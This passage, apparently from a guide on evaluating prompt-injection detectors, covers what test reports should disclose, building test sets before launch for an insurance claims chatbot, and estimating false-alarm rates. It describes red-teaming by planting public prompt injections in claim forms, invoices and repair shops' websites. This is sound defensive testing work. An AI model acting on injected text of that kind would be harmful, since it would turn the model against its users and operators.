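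- the number of separate templates, scenarios or conversations, and the number of responses per prompt
- whether the defence's developers had access to the prompts or to others from the same source, and which data they used to set the threshold
- the system prompt, tools and other safeguards in place during the test
- for adaptive attacks, what the attackers knew, how many attempts they had and how much time and money they could spend

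OpenAI's playbook calls for much of the information about the tested system and the attackers' budget. It also calls for evaluators to state which claim the test was designed to support and how they checked for problems such as leaked questions or a model that recognised the test.

Reports also need an argument that the prompts suit the intended use. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) asks which population of interactions a test represents and why that population is appropriate. A team can answer both questions by writing "we sampled these from March's support chats, and the product hasn't changed since", but not by writing "we used five leading benchmarks".

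Teams that have to keep their prompts private can still publish everything in the list, along with a few invented examples. An outside evaluator with access to the private prompts could check that the description is accurate.

### Testing before launch, without any logs

A new product has no traffic to sample, so its team has to guess what inputs it will get. OpenAI tells developers to use test data that represents the inputs they expect, and gives three support tickets as an example. But it acknowledges that nobody has a definitive process yet for building tests around one organisation's product.

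An insurance company that wants to release a chatbot for claims probably has years of emails and calls in which customers asked its staff the sorts of questions the chatbot would get. These records can supply topics and rough proportions, although people may write more briefly to a chatbot and will try things with it that they wouldn't try with a person. If there are no such records, the team can list the tasks the product is for. For a customer-support agent, Anthropic suggests refunds, cancellations and escalations.

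The company can already test with its own system prompt and tools. To look for false alarms, it can run the tools on dummy accounts and check how much of the tools' output the detector flags.

If the team doesn't know the proportions, it can try several. With the detector from the reweighting example, the false-positive rate is 0.58% if 10% of messages are pasted documents and 2.1% if half of them are. If the company can accept 2.1%, it doesn't need a better guess before launch. If it can accept 0.58% but not 2.1%, then before testing further it should find out how many customers will paste in documents.

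To choose attacks, the team can list every place where an outsider can put text that the model will read, such as claim forms, attached invoices and repair shops' websites. It can plant publicly available prompt injections in each place to find the obvious weaknesses, then pay someone to spend a few days attacking the complete system.

The team can replace some of its guesses by running a small pilot with the detector in the background, as in Anthropic's shadow deployment. If the detector flags none of 1,000 messages, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.3% on its alarm rate, provided that the messages are independent. They won't be if 50 employees each sent 20 of them. With a correlation of 0.1 between one person's messages, the 1,000 messages provide as much information as about 345 independent ones, and the limit rises to about 0.9%. Employees also know the company's vocabulary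 and have fewer car accidents to report than its customers do, so the team should repeat the measurement in the first weeks after launch.
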